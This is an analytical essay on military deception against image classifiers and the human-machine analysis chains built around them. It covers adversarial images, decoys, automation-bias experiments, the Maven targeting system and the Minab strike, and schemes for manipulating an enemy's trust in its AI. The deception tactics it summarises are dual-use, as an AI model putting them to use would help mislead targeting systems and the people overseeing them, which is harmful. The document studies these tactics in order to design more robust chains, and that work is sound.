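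*LAION-C* (2025) measures how far people and models misjudge the same pictures. Its measure, error consistency, is 0 if two observers get the same pictures right and wrong no more often than chance, and 1 if they always do. Between people and models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Suppose that a person and a model each misjudge 30 per cent of pictures. By chance, both would be right or both wrong on 58 per cent of them (0.7² + 0.3²). An error consistency of 0.3 closes 30 per cent of the gap between 58 and 100, which gives 70.6 per cent and means that both misjudge the same 15.3 per cent of pictures. A picture that fools the model therefore has a 51 per cent chance of fooling the person (15.3/30), compared with 30 per cent for a picture chosen at random. A deceiver who tests a decoy on one observer learns only a little about whether it will fool the other.

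### Adversarial images seen by people

The user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) gives little reason to rely on analysts to protect a model by spotting altered pictures. Participants saw 50 pictures, half of them altered to fool vision-language models, and knew to look for alterations. They spotted 42 per cent of the altered pictures, and only 27 per cent when the changes were half as large.

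People can miss an alteration and still see the right object, though. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures so that a group of ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, for instance, or a spider for a snake. They then tried the pictures on two networks outside that group, and on 38 people who saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds. The alterations fooled the two networks 57 to 89 per cent of the time. They also made people err more often, but not by much. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with the same alterations turned upside down. (Their first experiment has the same number of participants in every group as the 2018 one, so it is probably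 the same data and not a replication.)

Veerabadran and colleagues then gave people unlimited time. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. They chose the version that the networks would pick only a few percentage points more often than chance. This is interesting for the study of vision but of little use to a deceiver, because people could choose a version without believing that it showed a cat.

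Training models to resist tampering may make their errors more like an analyst's. According to *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes designed against ordinary networks did not affect what people saw, while those designed against robust networks disrupted it significantly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar tendency, though only from informal observation. An attacker who can no longer use meaningless patterns may have to make the object look more like something else, which could mislead an analyst too. The disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found among robust models show that this convergence is far from complete.

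A deceiver without access to the enemy's model might try to guess how it will label a pattern. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 strange patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

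How often people agree with the network depends heavily on the wrong answers they are offered. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that when people in the earlier study chose from all 48 labels, they matched the network only about 10 per cent of the time. In a new experiment, they offered four labels that all shared the pattern's obvious features. For an orange curve that the network had called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People can apparently tell which colours and curves a network might respond to, but not which label it will give. A planner's intuition about a pattern is therefore less reliable than a test on the model itself.

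Xie, Ruan and colleagues note in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* that patterns used to deceive a model are often conspicuous enough to alert a person to the attempt. They propose camouflage intended to evade both models and people.

### Repeated errors and identical copies

A machine classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so a deceiver who finds a picture that works can use it again. Outdoors, however, a camera rarely receives the same input twice, and the deceiver must also find out that the picture worked. People repeat errors too. Pretending to hold a military exercise deceived them in 1941 and again in 1973.

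The effect of identical copies is easy to misjudge. Suppose that a decoy has a 60 per cent chance of fooling any one observer, and that ten observers see the same picture:

| | Ten independent analysts | Ten copies of one classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of fooling all ten | 0.6% | 60% |
| Chance of fooling at least one | 99.99% | 60% |

Copies of a classifier are no easier to fool on average than analysts, but a given deception fools either all of the copies or none of them. A deceiver who needs every observer to overlook a convoy should therefore prefer to face the copies, while one who wants at least one observer to waste a missile on a dummy should prefer the analysts.

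Real analysts are not independent either, because they read the same briefings and their eyes work in similar ways. On the pictures made by Reznik and colleagues, two people agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. Two models from a group of 17 that were not used to make the pictures agreed only 67.2 per cent of the time, about as often as a model agreed with a person. On those pictures, a second model would give an army more varied answers than a second analyst would.

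Other results suggest that different models share many flaws. The alterations that Elsayed and colleagues designed to fool ten networks also worked well on two others. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), which compared how people and networks read charts, found that the networks agreed with one another more than with people. Xu and colleagues found that models with related designs had similar patterns of agreement with human errors. The protection a second model gives therefore depends on how much it differs from the first and on whether the deceiver has prepared for both. For example, the decal tested in the simulated city fooled one model far more often than another.

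Identical copies of a model also help the defender. Once developers have pictures of a new dummy, they can retrain one model and send it to every unit. Each analyst has to learn about the dummy separately, although a warning with a photograph may reach analysts before the retrained model reaches the machines.

### Attention and hidden objects

A program examines the last picture of a night shift just as it examined the first. People get tired, and even alert experts overlook things they are not searching for, as the radiologists overlooked the gorilla. But a program's steady attention is only useful if it can recognise what the picture shows.

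Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Align and Surpass Human Camouflaged Perception*, tested people and vision-language models on objects that blend into their surroundings. They hand-picked the hardest pictures from four collections. People had ten seconds for each picture, about the average time the researchers' own model needed. Each observer reported whether the picture contained a hidden object and drew a box around it. In the table, a box is "roughly right" if its overlap with the true box is at least 30 per cent of the area the two cover together, and "accurate" if at least 50 per cent.

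| Observer | Correct about presence | Box roughly right | Box accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 49% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 15% | 11% |
| The same Qwen model after special training | 92% | 61% | 55% |

GPT-4.1 looks much better than people in the first column and much worse in the last. This may be because it tended to answer yes, which helps in a test full of hidden objects. The two Qwen rows are more informative. Training for this task took a small model from much worse than people to somewhat better, so the comparison depends more on preparation than on whether the observer is a machine.

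The ten-second limit makes the comparison fair for a drone crew, but not for an analyst who has hours. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. However, *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) found later that year that vision-language models still had difficulty separating figures from cluttered backgrounds.

Camouflage for soldiers affects people and detectors in broadly similar ways, according to *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025). The researchers pasted a man in one of four camouflage suits into photographs of a town and of open bushland. They then tested six people and YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector built for speed, on 64 of these pictures. When the detector was more confident, people found the man faster (a correlation of −0.65 between confidence and search time) and could recognise him further from where they were looking (0.76).

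The exception came at close range, where a high-contrast mottled suit in bushland colours broke up the man's outline and the detector did badly even though he was large in the picture. Against the town, the detector became more confident as he moved away. People pointed to the wrong place in only 0.3 per cent of all trials, so they were harder to deceive than the detector where the two differed most. However, only six people took part, and two of them were among the researchers. In 14 frames from a film of a real person in a wood, the correlation with recognition fell to 0.58 and the correlation with search time was no longer significant.

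### Earlier estimates and extra sensors

A classifier that isn't influenced by an earlier estimate reports the real battery at the "impossible" site. But because it starts from even odds, it overestimates the probability of a battery at such sites. Suppose that ten of 1,000 objects there are batteries, with the same detection rates as before. The signature appears on eight batteries and about 40 other objects. The classifier gives each of these 48 objects a 95 per cent probability of being a battery, although only 17 per cent of them are. An analyst who says 17 per cent is therefore right as long as the prior odds are correct. The machine's lack of preconceptions helps only when the analyst's preconceptions are wrong, but a deceiver will try to choose those occasions.

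People also use thermal cameras and radar images, which weakens the argument about sensors. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues had 23 Czech military students search a training range for real and dummy mortars and related equipment, about 180 to 360 metres away. The students used the naked eye and six instruments, including a thermal scope and a small drone. In one of the study's tables, the naked eye has the highest detection rate, at 92 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the thermal scope and 65 per cent for the drone, but the study's conclusions list the thermal scope as one of the two most effective tools. The students always started with the naked eye, which makes the rates even harder to compare.

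This pilot cannot show which sensor is best, but a person interpreted what the sensor detected in every case. Machines have an advantage over people mainly when there is too much data for people to examine, or when the data do not form a picture people can read. Even then, a classifier may use the wrong part of the data, as the radar networks did when they identified vehicles from the ground around them.

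### Hiders and finders

Some writers expect better sensors and AI to make deception nearly impossible. Around 2000, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". A later essay in Foreign Affairs argued that there would be "nowhere to hide" once quantum sensors and other new technologies came into use.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, quote both predictions and argue the opposite, that AI gives "hiders" a larger advantage than "finders". A hider has complete data about its own forces, while a finder works from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data about someone else's. The hider could use its data to train a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. The method is known for producing fake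 photographs of faces, but Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce the sensor signatures of military equipment.

Geist and Blumenthal imagine a "fog of war machine", an automated planner that arranges decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment. It could create a convincing false picture, or one that makes no sense to either people or machines. They also doubt that the side doing the searching can reliably combine data from many sensors about many moving objects. Programs that do this depend on approximations and built-in assumptions, which the side that is hiding could exploit. They expect the result to be a more nervous world, in which no country can be sure what its rivals have.

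Geist and Blumenthal's argument about data is strong, but it overlooks that an army seldom knows how the enemy's model weights each cue, even though it knows what its own launcher looks like. Many printed patterns have worked poorly outdoors, which shows how much this matters. Someone also has to build an object that reflects or emits the computer-generated signature before it can serve as a decoy. Geist and Blumenthal offer no experiment, and the wooden and inflatable dummies in Ukraine work without any such planner.

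The claim that there will be nowhere to hide has a different weakness, because a sensor can detect an object without identifying it. Suppose that sensors find all 100,000 vehicle-sized objects in a region, 50 of which are launchers. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other objects for launchers. It raises about 1,050 alerts, of which fewer than 5 per cent are correct. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates checks these alerts, about 45 launchers and ten other objects remain, so 82 per cent of the alerts are correct. Extra sensors can therefore remove most of the false alarms caused by ordinary traffic. But if the enemy adds 50 dummies that copy a launcher's signature on both sensors, about 45 of them will pass both checks, and only 45 per cent of the alerts will be correct.

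Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two U.S. Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, take a position between the two. They accept that armies can no longer hide large movements, and advise commanders to influence how people and AI interpret what they see. Their oldest example is the battle of Cannae in 216 BCE. The Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army, including the weak troops in the centre of his line. They attacked the centre as he had hoped, and his stronger troops surrounded them. A classifier could have labelled every unit correctly without warning the Romans of the trap.

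Askew and Salinas also suggest flooding the enemy's AI with false signals and data unlike anything it was trained on, partly so that the enemy's commanders stop trusting it. They report no test of this tactic, and it could backfire if the commanders turn instead to analysts who are harder to deceive.

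## What happens when machines and analysts work in one chain

Armies usually link classifiers and analysts in an analysis chain, the sequence of machines and people that turns sensor data into a decision. The classifier's output usually determines what the analyst looks at, and the analyst's report goes to people who see neither the picture nor the classifier's score. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, warn that an adversary can attack every step in building and using a machine-learning model. They also list poor teaming between people and machines among the common reasons such projects fail. A deceiver can exploit how each step in the chain depends on the one before it.

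### How a false detection gains a story

In an invented case, a satellite photographs a wooden launcher on gravel near a bridge, and a classifier gives "launcher" a probability of 0.91. This is above the alert threshold of 0.80, so the system draws a box around the object, labels it and sends it to an analyst. She has 40 alerts to clear before her shift ends. She remembers that an air defence brigade left its barracks last week, and writes, "Probable S-300 launcher, possibly from the brigade that moved." A colleague who combines reports from several sources also has an intercepted radio signal from the district. He writes that an S-300 battery is deploying to protect the bridge. The commander reads that sentence and orders a strike.

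The classifier had no information about the brigade or the bridge. The analyst inferred from its label that the object belonged to a unit she knew could be there, and her colleague inferred the unit's purpose. The deceiver supplied only a wooden shape, and the enemy's own staff came up with the rest of the story. A single decoy can thus exploit both the cues a classifier learned in training and the expectations of the people who read its output.

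The doubt was lost along the chain when the threshold reduced the classifier's score of 0.91 to a yes and the colleague left out "probable" and "possibly". The score was already too high, because the classifier had not been trained on any dummies.

The colleague may also have counted the same evidence twice. Suppose he puts the odds of a battery near the bridge at 1 to 4. He lets the alert multiply them by 10 and the analyst's report multiply them by 5:

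1/4 × 10 × 5 = 12.5

That is a probability of 93 per cent. But if the analyst mostly repeated the label, her report might deserve a ratio of only 1.2:

1/4 × 10 × 1.2 = 3

The probability is then 75 per cent. Garbo's and Brutus's reports encouraged the same mistake, but the British had to work to make the two agents agree, while a label produces agreement without any effort from the deceiver.

Errors can pass through such a chain even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed and three people died. Established practice was to default to the automated settings, which made it more likely that a machine's error would lead to a launch.

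### A decoy must fool both observers, but concealment need fool only one

Suppose that a machine accepts 95 per cent of decoys as real, and that an analyst who has not seen the machine's verdict accepts 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, the share of decoys that gets past both is:

0.95 × 0.60 = 57 per cent

Now suppose that seeing the label "launcher" raises the analyst's acceptance rate to 85 per cent:

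0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81 per cent

The analyst's and the machine's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both look at the same picture and a good copy may fool both. But this matters little in this example compared with the influence of the label. Even if every decoy that fooled the analyst also fooled the machine, only 60 per cent of all decoys would pass.

The label also helps the analyst, which is one reason people come to rely on it. Suppose it raises the share of real launchers that she accepts from 90 to 96 per cent. If half of 100 alerts are real and half are decoys, an analyst without the label passes on 45 real launchers and 30 decoys, so 60 per cent of her reports are right. With the label, she passes on 48 real launchers and about 42 decoys, so only 53 per cent are right, barely more than the 50 per cent she would get by passing on every alert.

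Hiding a real launcher is a different problem. Suppose the machine misses 40 of 100 hidden launchers. The analyst sees the other 60 and, without the influence of the label, dismisses 10 per cent of them:

40 + (0.10 × 60) = 46 launchers missed

A perfect analyst would reduce this only to 40, because she never sees the launchers that the machine missed. Halving the machine's miss rate would reduce it to 28. An army that wants to hide something from this chain should therefore concentrate on the machine, but a decoy has to fool both the machine and the analyst.

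People who trust the machine too much can be misled when it reports nothing, as well as by its alerts. When the machine misses a launcher, there is no alert or report. Someone may then write "no launchers observed", which a commander can easily read as "no launchers present". Suppose the commander starts from even odds that a launcher is in the area. The chain misses 46 per cent of launchers, and when there is no launcher it correctly reports nothing 95 per cent of the time. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the commander's estimate to 33 per cent. A commander who believes that the chain misses only 10 per cent of launchers will lower the estimate to about 10 per cent.

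### Searching where the machine points

An alert also affects where people look, so a decoy that triggers one may better protect a real launcher nearby. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this effect on attention in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, with eight military personnel and eight civilians. Participants searched hilly terrain, projected on three walls of a room, for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier. Occasionally a nuclear device appeared close to a tank or a soldier. Participants knew that reporting the device took priority over everything else.

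People found the device 72 per cent of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a tank with an arrow pointing to it. The researchers had adjusted the contrast to make the device stand out more than the ordinary targets. The arrows did help people find mines much faster, and about as accurately as without them.

Part of the 19-point gap may have arisen because people had less time to notice the device. The arrow quickly led them to the tank, and the trial ended once they reported it. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which could have affected how people searched around them. But it makes little difference to a deceiver with a decoy near a real launcher whether the alert narrows the analyst's attention or ends the search sooner.

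People seem to search more widely when they know the machine makes mistakes. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that searchers noticed unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), probably from the same research, describes 16 military personnel who piloted an unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets with cues that were 100 or 75 per cent reliable. If this result holds for analysts, a mistake by a machine that is nearly always right gives a deceiver a better opportunity than a mistake by a less reliable one.

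*Enhancing visual search performance* reports three newer experiments, which used a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. Cues improved search in all three, but people also followed wrong cues blindly. They showed only a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue, so the evidence that people follow a wrong cue is stronger than the evidence that they overlook what is beside a correct one.

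### Doctors with a wrong second opinion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, aided by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

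| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice, which probably helped the radiologists reach about 80 per cent. A fair measure would compare wrong advice with no advice. The error rate of 30 per cent was also high, and the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product. Still, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The study began with ten correct suggestions, and a deceiver might similarly let the enemy's machine succeed until people trust it.

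Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On the scans where the AI marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers found nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only about three readers, so the result for the very experienced ones could easily be luck.

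Researchers also measure automation bias in different ways. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) had participants estimate the proportion of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with AI advice. It counted only cases in which a participant abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists a language model's risk estimates for breast images and counted an answer as biased if it matched the model's incorrect suggestion. That count can include mistakes the trainees would have made alone, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

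Studies may overstate automation bias when their participants are bored or inexpert. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

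These results make it unsafe to assume that a person and a machine will catch each other's errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, raises the same doubt. It also describes the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

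Horowitz and Kahn studied both problems in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the person then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that was either well tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and people could keep or change their answer.

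Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always an error, and these rates measure reliance on AI more directly than automation bias.

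People who had done well in practice also relied on the AI less, which is sensible because they had less need of advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This suggests that a deceiver gains more from fooling the machine when the picture is hard to judge, since the analyst is then less sure of her own view.

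Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets adopted wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The denominators include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

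The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both. Military training may explain this difference, but the cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft and took part three years after the public. The researchers adjusted for practice performance, but not for everything else that might distinguish people who choose a military academy.

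Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Someone who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If 702 people each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in 45 per cent of them, there would be about 1,580 trials without excluding any for prior agreement, which is close to the 1,592 analysed.

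People sometimes reject good advice from machines. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of machines could cause more such errors.

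Neither aircraft experiment tested what happens when the machine flags nothing. Every participant judged every aircraft, whereas in many real chains people examine a picture only if the machine has flagged it. The results therefore apply much more to decoys than to concealment.

### When the machine writes the story

In the invented case, people supplied the story about the brigade and the bridge, but a language model can now write it. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) argues that analysts may give a model's assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. She adds that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that an analyst under time pressure may accept their text uncritically.

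Pfaff is also concerned that a model can influence how analysts frame a problem and which explanations they consider before they reach a conclusion. This could be more harmful than a wrong label. An analyst who sees the word "launcher" can still ask whether the object is a dummy, but a paragraph about an S-300 battery protecting a bridge leads her to ask about the battery's range and purpose. The paragraph may also partly repeat patterns from the model's training data.

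Pfaff offers an argument but no experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A researcher could test it by giving analysts the same wrong identification as a bare label, as a label with a probability, and as a fluent paragraph. If the paragraph misled more analysts, the wording would be the cause, because the underlying evidence would be the same.

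### Maven and the Minab strike

The best-known working chain is the American military's Maven Smart System. It combines image recognition and other machine learning with data from many sources to help staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, U.S. Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

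In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) confirm that the military has used Maven for targeting decisions in that conflict. They note that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems. They argue that because militaries rely on so much data, corrupting it is a military strategy in itself. A deceiver who alters a database may not need to build decoys for satellites to photograph.

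A machine can be hard to remove from such a chain, even after its users decide not to trust it. In February 2026, the Trump administration barred the AI company Anthropic from federal contracts in a dispute over restrictions on military use of its models. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Anthropic's Claude from critical systems. The dispute did not involve deception, but an army might face the same difficulty if it discovered that an enemy had learned to fool its model.

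Speed also limits checking. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If ten people were on duty for all 24 hours, they would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target. The real number of reviewers is not public, so this figure is only an illustration.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Nobody has shown that enemy deception caused the strike. If old data caused it, the error was in the file before any analyst read it, and a second analyst reading the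 same file could have repeated it.

Heavy reliance on a machine can also come from standard procedures rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that these procedures may instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures, and warning individual analysts about bias will not correct it.

### Attacks on trust itself

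A deceiver can try to change how far people trust a machine without changing what the machine detects. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis by a U.S. Marine captain, describes two ways to do this. The deceiver can create unjustified trust, so that the enemy keeps using a machine the deceiver has compromised, or unjustified mistrust, so that the enemy checks a working machine too closely or stops using it.

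Thompson imagines an army that wants to create unjustified mistrust in its enemy's image classifier. The army places a decoy aircraft on a runway in one country, waits for a satellite to photograph it, and then hides it. The army then publishes evidence that the real aircraft was refuelling in another country, too far away to have reached the runway in time for the photograph. After several such incidents, the enemy may conclude that its classifier has a fault and spend time looking for it.

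Suppose an agency has checked 50 alerts and found 45 of them correct, or 90 per cent. If an adversary then uses decoy aircraft near a runway to cause ten false alerts, the record falls to 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. A commander who requires 80 per cent before a strike will stop acting on alerts, including those from areas without decoys. The mistrust is justified around the runway, where the classifier did mistake decoys for aircraft, but not in those other areas. The agency can limit the damage by keeping separate records for different places and types of object.

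Creating unjustified trust requires more knowledge, because the deceiver must know how the enemy's machine will fail and be able to control when it does. Thompson suggests drawing attention to the machine's good test results while withholding the inputs that make it fail. The deceiver then uses those inputs at the moment of an attack, when the enemy's plans depend on the machine working.

Thompson sees serious risks in persuading an enemy to trust a faulty machine. A machine that misidentifies objects might lead the enemy to strike civilians, and the demand for retaliation could escalate the war beyond what either side wanted. The enemy might also find and repair the fault, in which case the deceiver would have persuaded it to trust a machine that works.

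Thompson ran no experiment, and few of the studies he cites used military participants. Still, the searchers looked around more when cues were unreliable, which suggests that people adjust their trust to how reliable a machine has been. It is unclear whether a loss of trust would help the deceiver. Analysts who distrust the machine rely more on their own expectations, as in the paradox of alertness, so a deceiver gains only if those expectations are wrong or the analysts are too slow without the machine.

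### Chinese writing on when to overrule the machine

The Chinese military plans to deceive enemy AI and sees its own officers' reliance on AI as a weakness that training should remove. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue side's artillery appeared to destroy the Red side's guns. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and false signatures of troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at them, and the firing revealed Blue's positions. When the controllers stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

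This example comes closer than most to testing a whole chain, but the account comes from the winning commander. It does not separate the machine's errors from those of the people who approved the fire. It also does not compare the result with an attack planned without AI, so the decoys might have worked just as well against staff with binoculars and maps.

The Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended training them to judge when to trust or overrule the AI. Simulations would include deception, and officers would practise spotting bad advice in war games between people and machines. According to later commentary, instructors should be able to see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and explain why.

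Such training could backfire if the algorithm is wrong too often in the exercises. Officers who encounter deception in half of their war games may learn to overrule advice that is nearly always right in the field. Instructors would therefore have to record both how often officers detect errors and how often they reject correct advice. Defense One reports no results from the training, so its account shows what worries Chinese planners but not whether their remedy works.

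### Judging before seeing the label

The simplest way to reduce the influence of the machine's label is to hide it until the analyst has recorded her own judgement. In the invented case, if she then kept to that judgement, the share of decoys that pass both observers would fall from 81 to 57 per cent. If seeing the label led her to abandon a quarter of her correct rejections, she would end up accepting 70 per cent of decoys, and 67 per cent would pass both observers.

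Recording an answer before seeing the advice is only a partial remedy, because people in the aircraft experiments did this and some still gave up a correct answer. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment did far worse with wrong advice, but their task was too different for the comparison to show how much the order matters. To measure that, a trial would have to give analysts the same pictures in both orders, with the advice shown either before or after they record their own answer.

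Recording the analyst's first judgement also lets the person who writes the combined report use it as separate evidence, even if the analyst later changes her mind. An agency can then count how often the machine leads analysts to change a right answer to a wrong one, as the pathology experiment did.

An analyst who receives only flagged pictures already knows how the machine classified them. To hide the classification, the agency has to mix in unflagged pictures. This takes time, but it also lets the analyst look for hidden objects that the machine missed.

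### Sampling what the machine discarded

Analysts can't find a launcher that the machine never flagged by checking alerts, however carefully they do it. Someone has to examine the discarded pictures, but checking a small random sample is unlikely to reveal much. If the 40 launchers that the machine missed are spread over 100,000 discarded pictures, a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.4 launchers on average and has only about a one in three chance of containing any.

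A targeted sample does better. Suppose 20 of the missed launchers are among 2,000 pictures that scored just below the threshold. An analyst who checked half of those pictures would see ten launchers and recognise nine, reducing total misses from 46 to 37. But very good concealment may push the score far below the threshold, so the agency should also check sites where it expects launchers and keep some of the sample random. It can also insert pictures of known hidden launchers to measure how many the machine misses.

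The selection of pictures an analyst receives can also affect their judgment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists see a higher proportion of cancers than usual, which may unconsciously change how readily they report cancer. An analyst who sees only alerts may similarly become too ready to report launchers. One who checks discarded pictures may become too reluctant to report them, because people tend to miss rare objects.

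Neither the aircraft nor the mammogram experiment tested sampling, so the case for it is mainly arithmetic. But the arithmetic is hard to dispute, because the other checks begin only after the machine has raised an alert.

### Keeping sources independent

An independent source can help against both decoys and concealment, but how much it helps depends on the rule for combining answers. Suppose a second team uses radar, without seeing the picture or the first team's verdict, and accepts 60 per cent of decoys and misses 30 per cent of real launchers. The table assumes that the two teams' errors are independent.

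| Arrangement | Decoys accepted | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst sees the label first | 81% | 42% |
| Analyst judges without the label | 57% | 46% |
| Analyst without the label, and the radar team must agree | 34% | 62% |
| Analyst without the label, or the radar team alone is enough | 83% | 14% |

Requiring both teams to agree before a strike keeps an army from wasting as many missiles on decoys, but makes it easier for the enemy to hide. Acting on either team's report does the reverse. A sensible compromise is to require agreement before a strike but take another look when either team reports something. The army can then use the second team's ability to find hidden launchers without firing at everything it reports.

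Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, wants people on the ground to provide the independent source. Otherwise, he argues, decision makers will be unable to check machine output against anything outside the data that produced it. He also notes that the data in systems such as Maven are overwhelmingly about enemy forces, with little about the society around them. A person near a site may know that a launcher is wooden or that a building is used as a school. Krohley runs a firm that specialises in intelligence analysis, and he reports no trial of his proposal. A human source can also be a double agent, and the Germans relied on double agents in 1944 without realising it.

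Pfaff recommends using several AI models along with human judgement and requiring analysts to mark which parts of a report came from AI and which prompts produced them. Several models reading the same false report are not independent sources, even if they differ in design. Marking the AI's contributions is more useful here, because whoever combines the reports can then see that an alert and an analyst's paragraph may rest on the same picture. In the invented case, that would be a reason to multiply the odds by 1.2 instead of 5 for the analyst's report.
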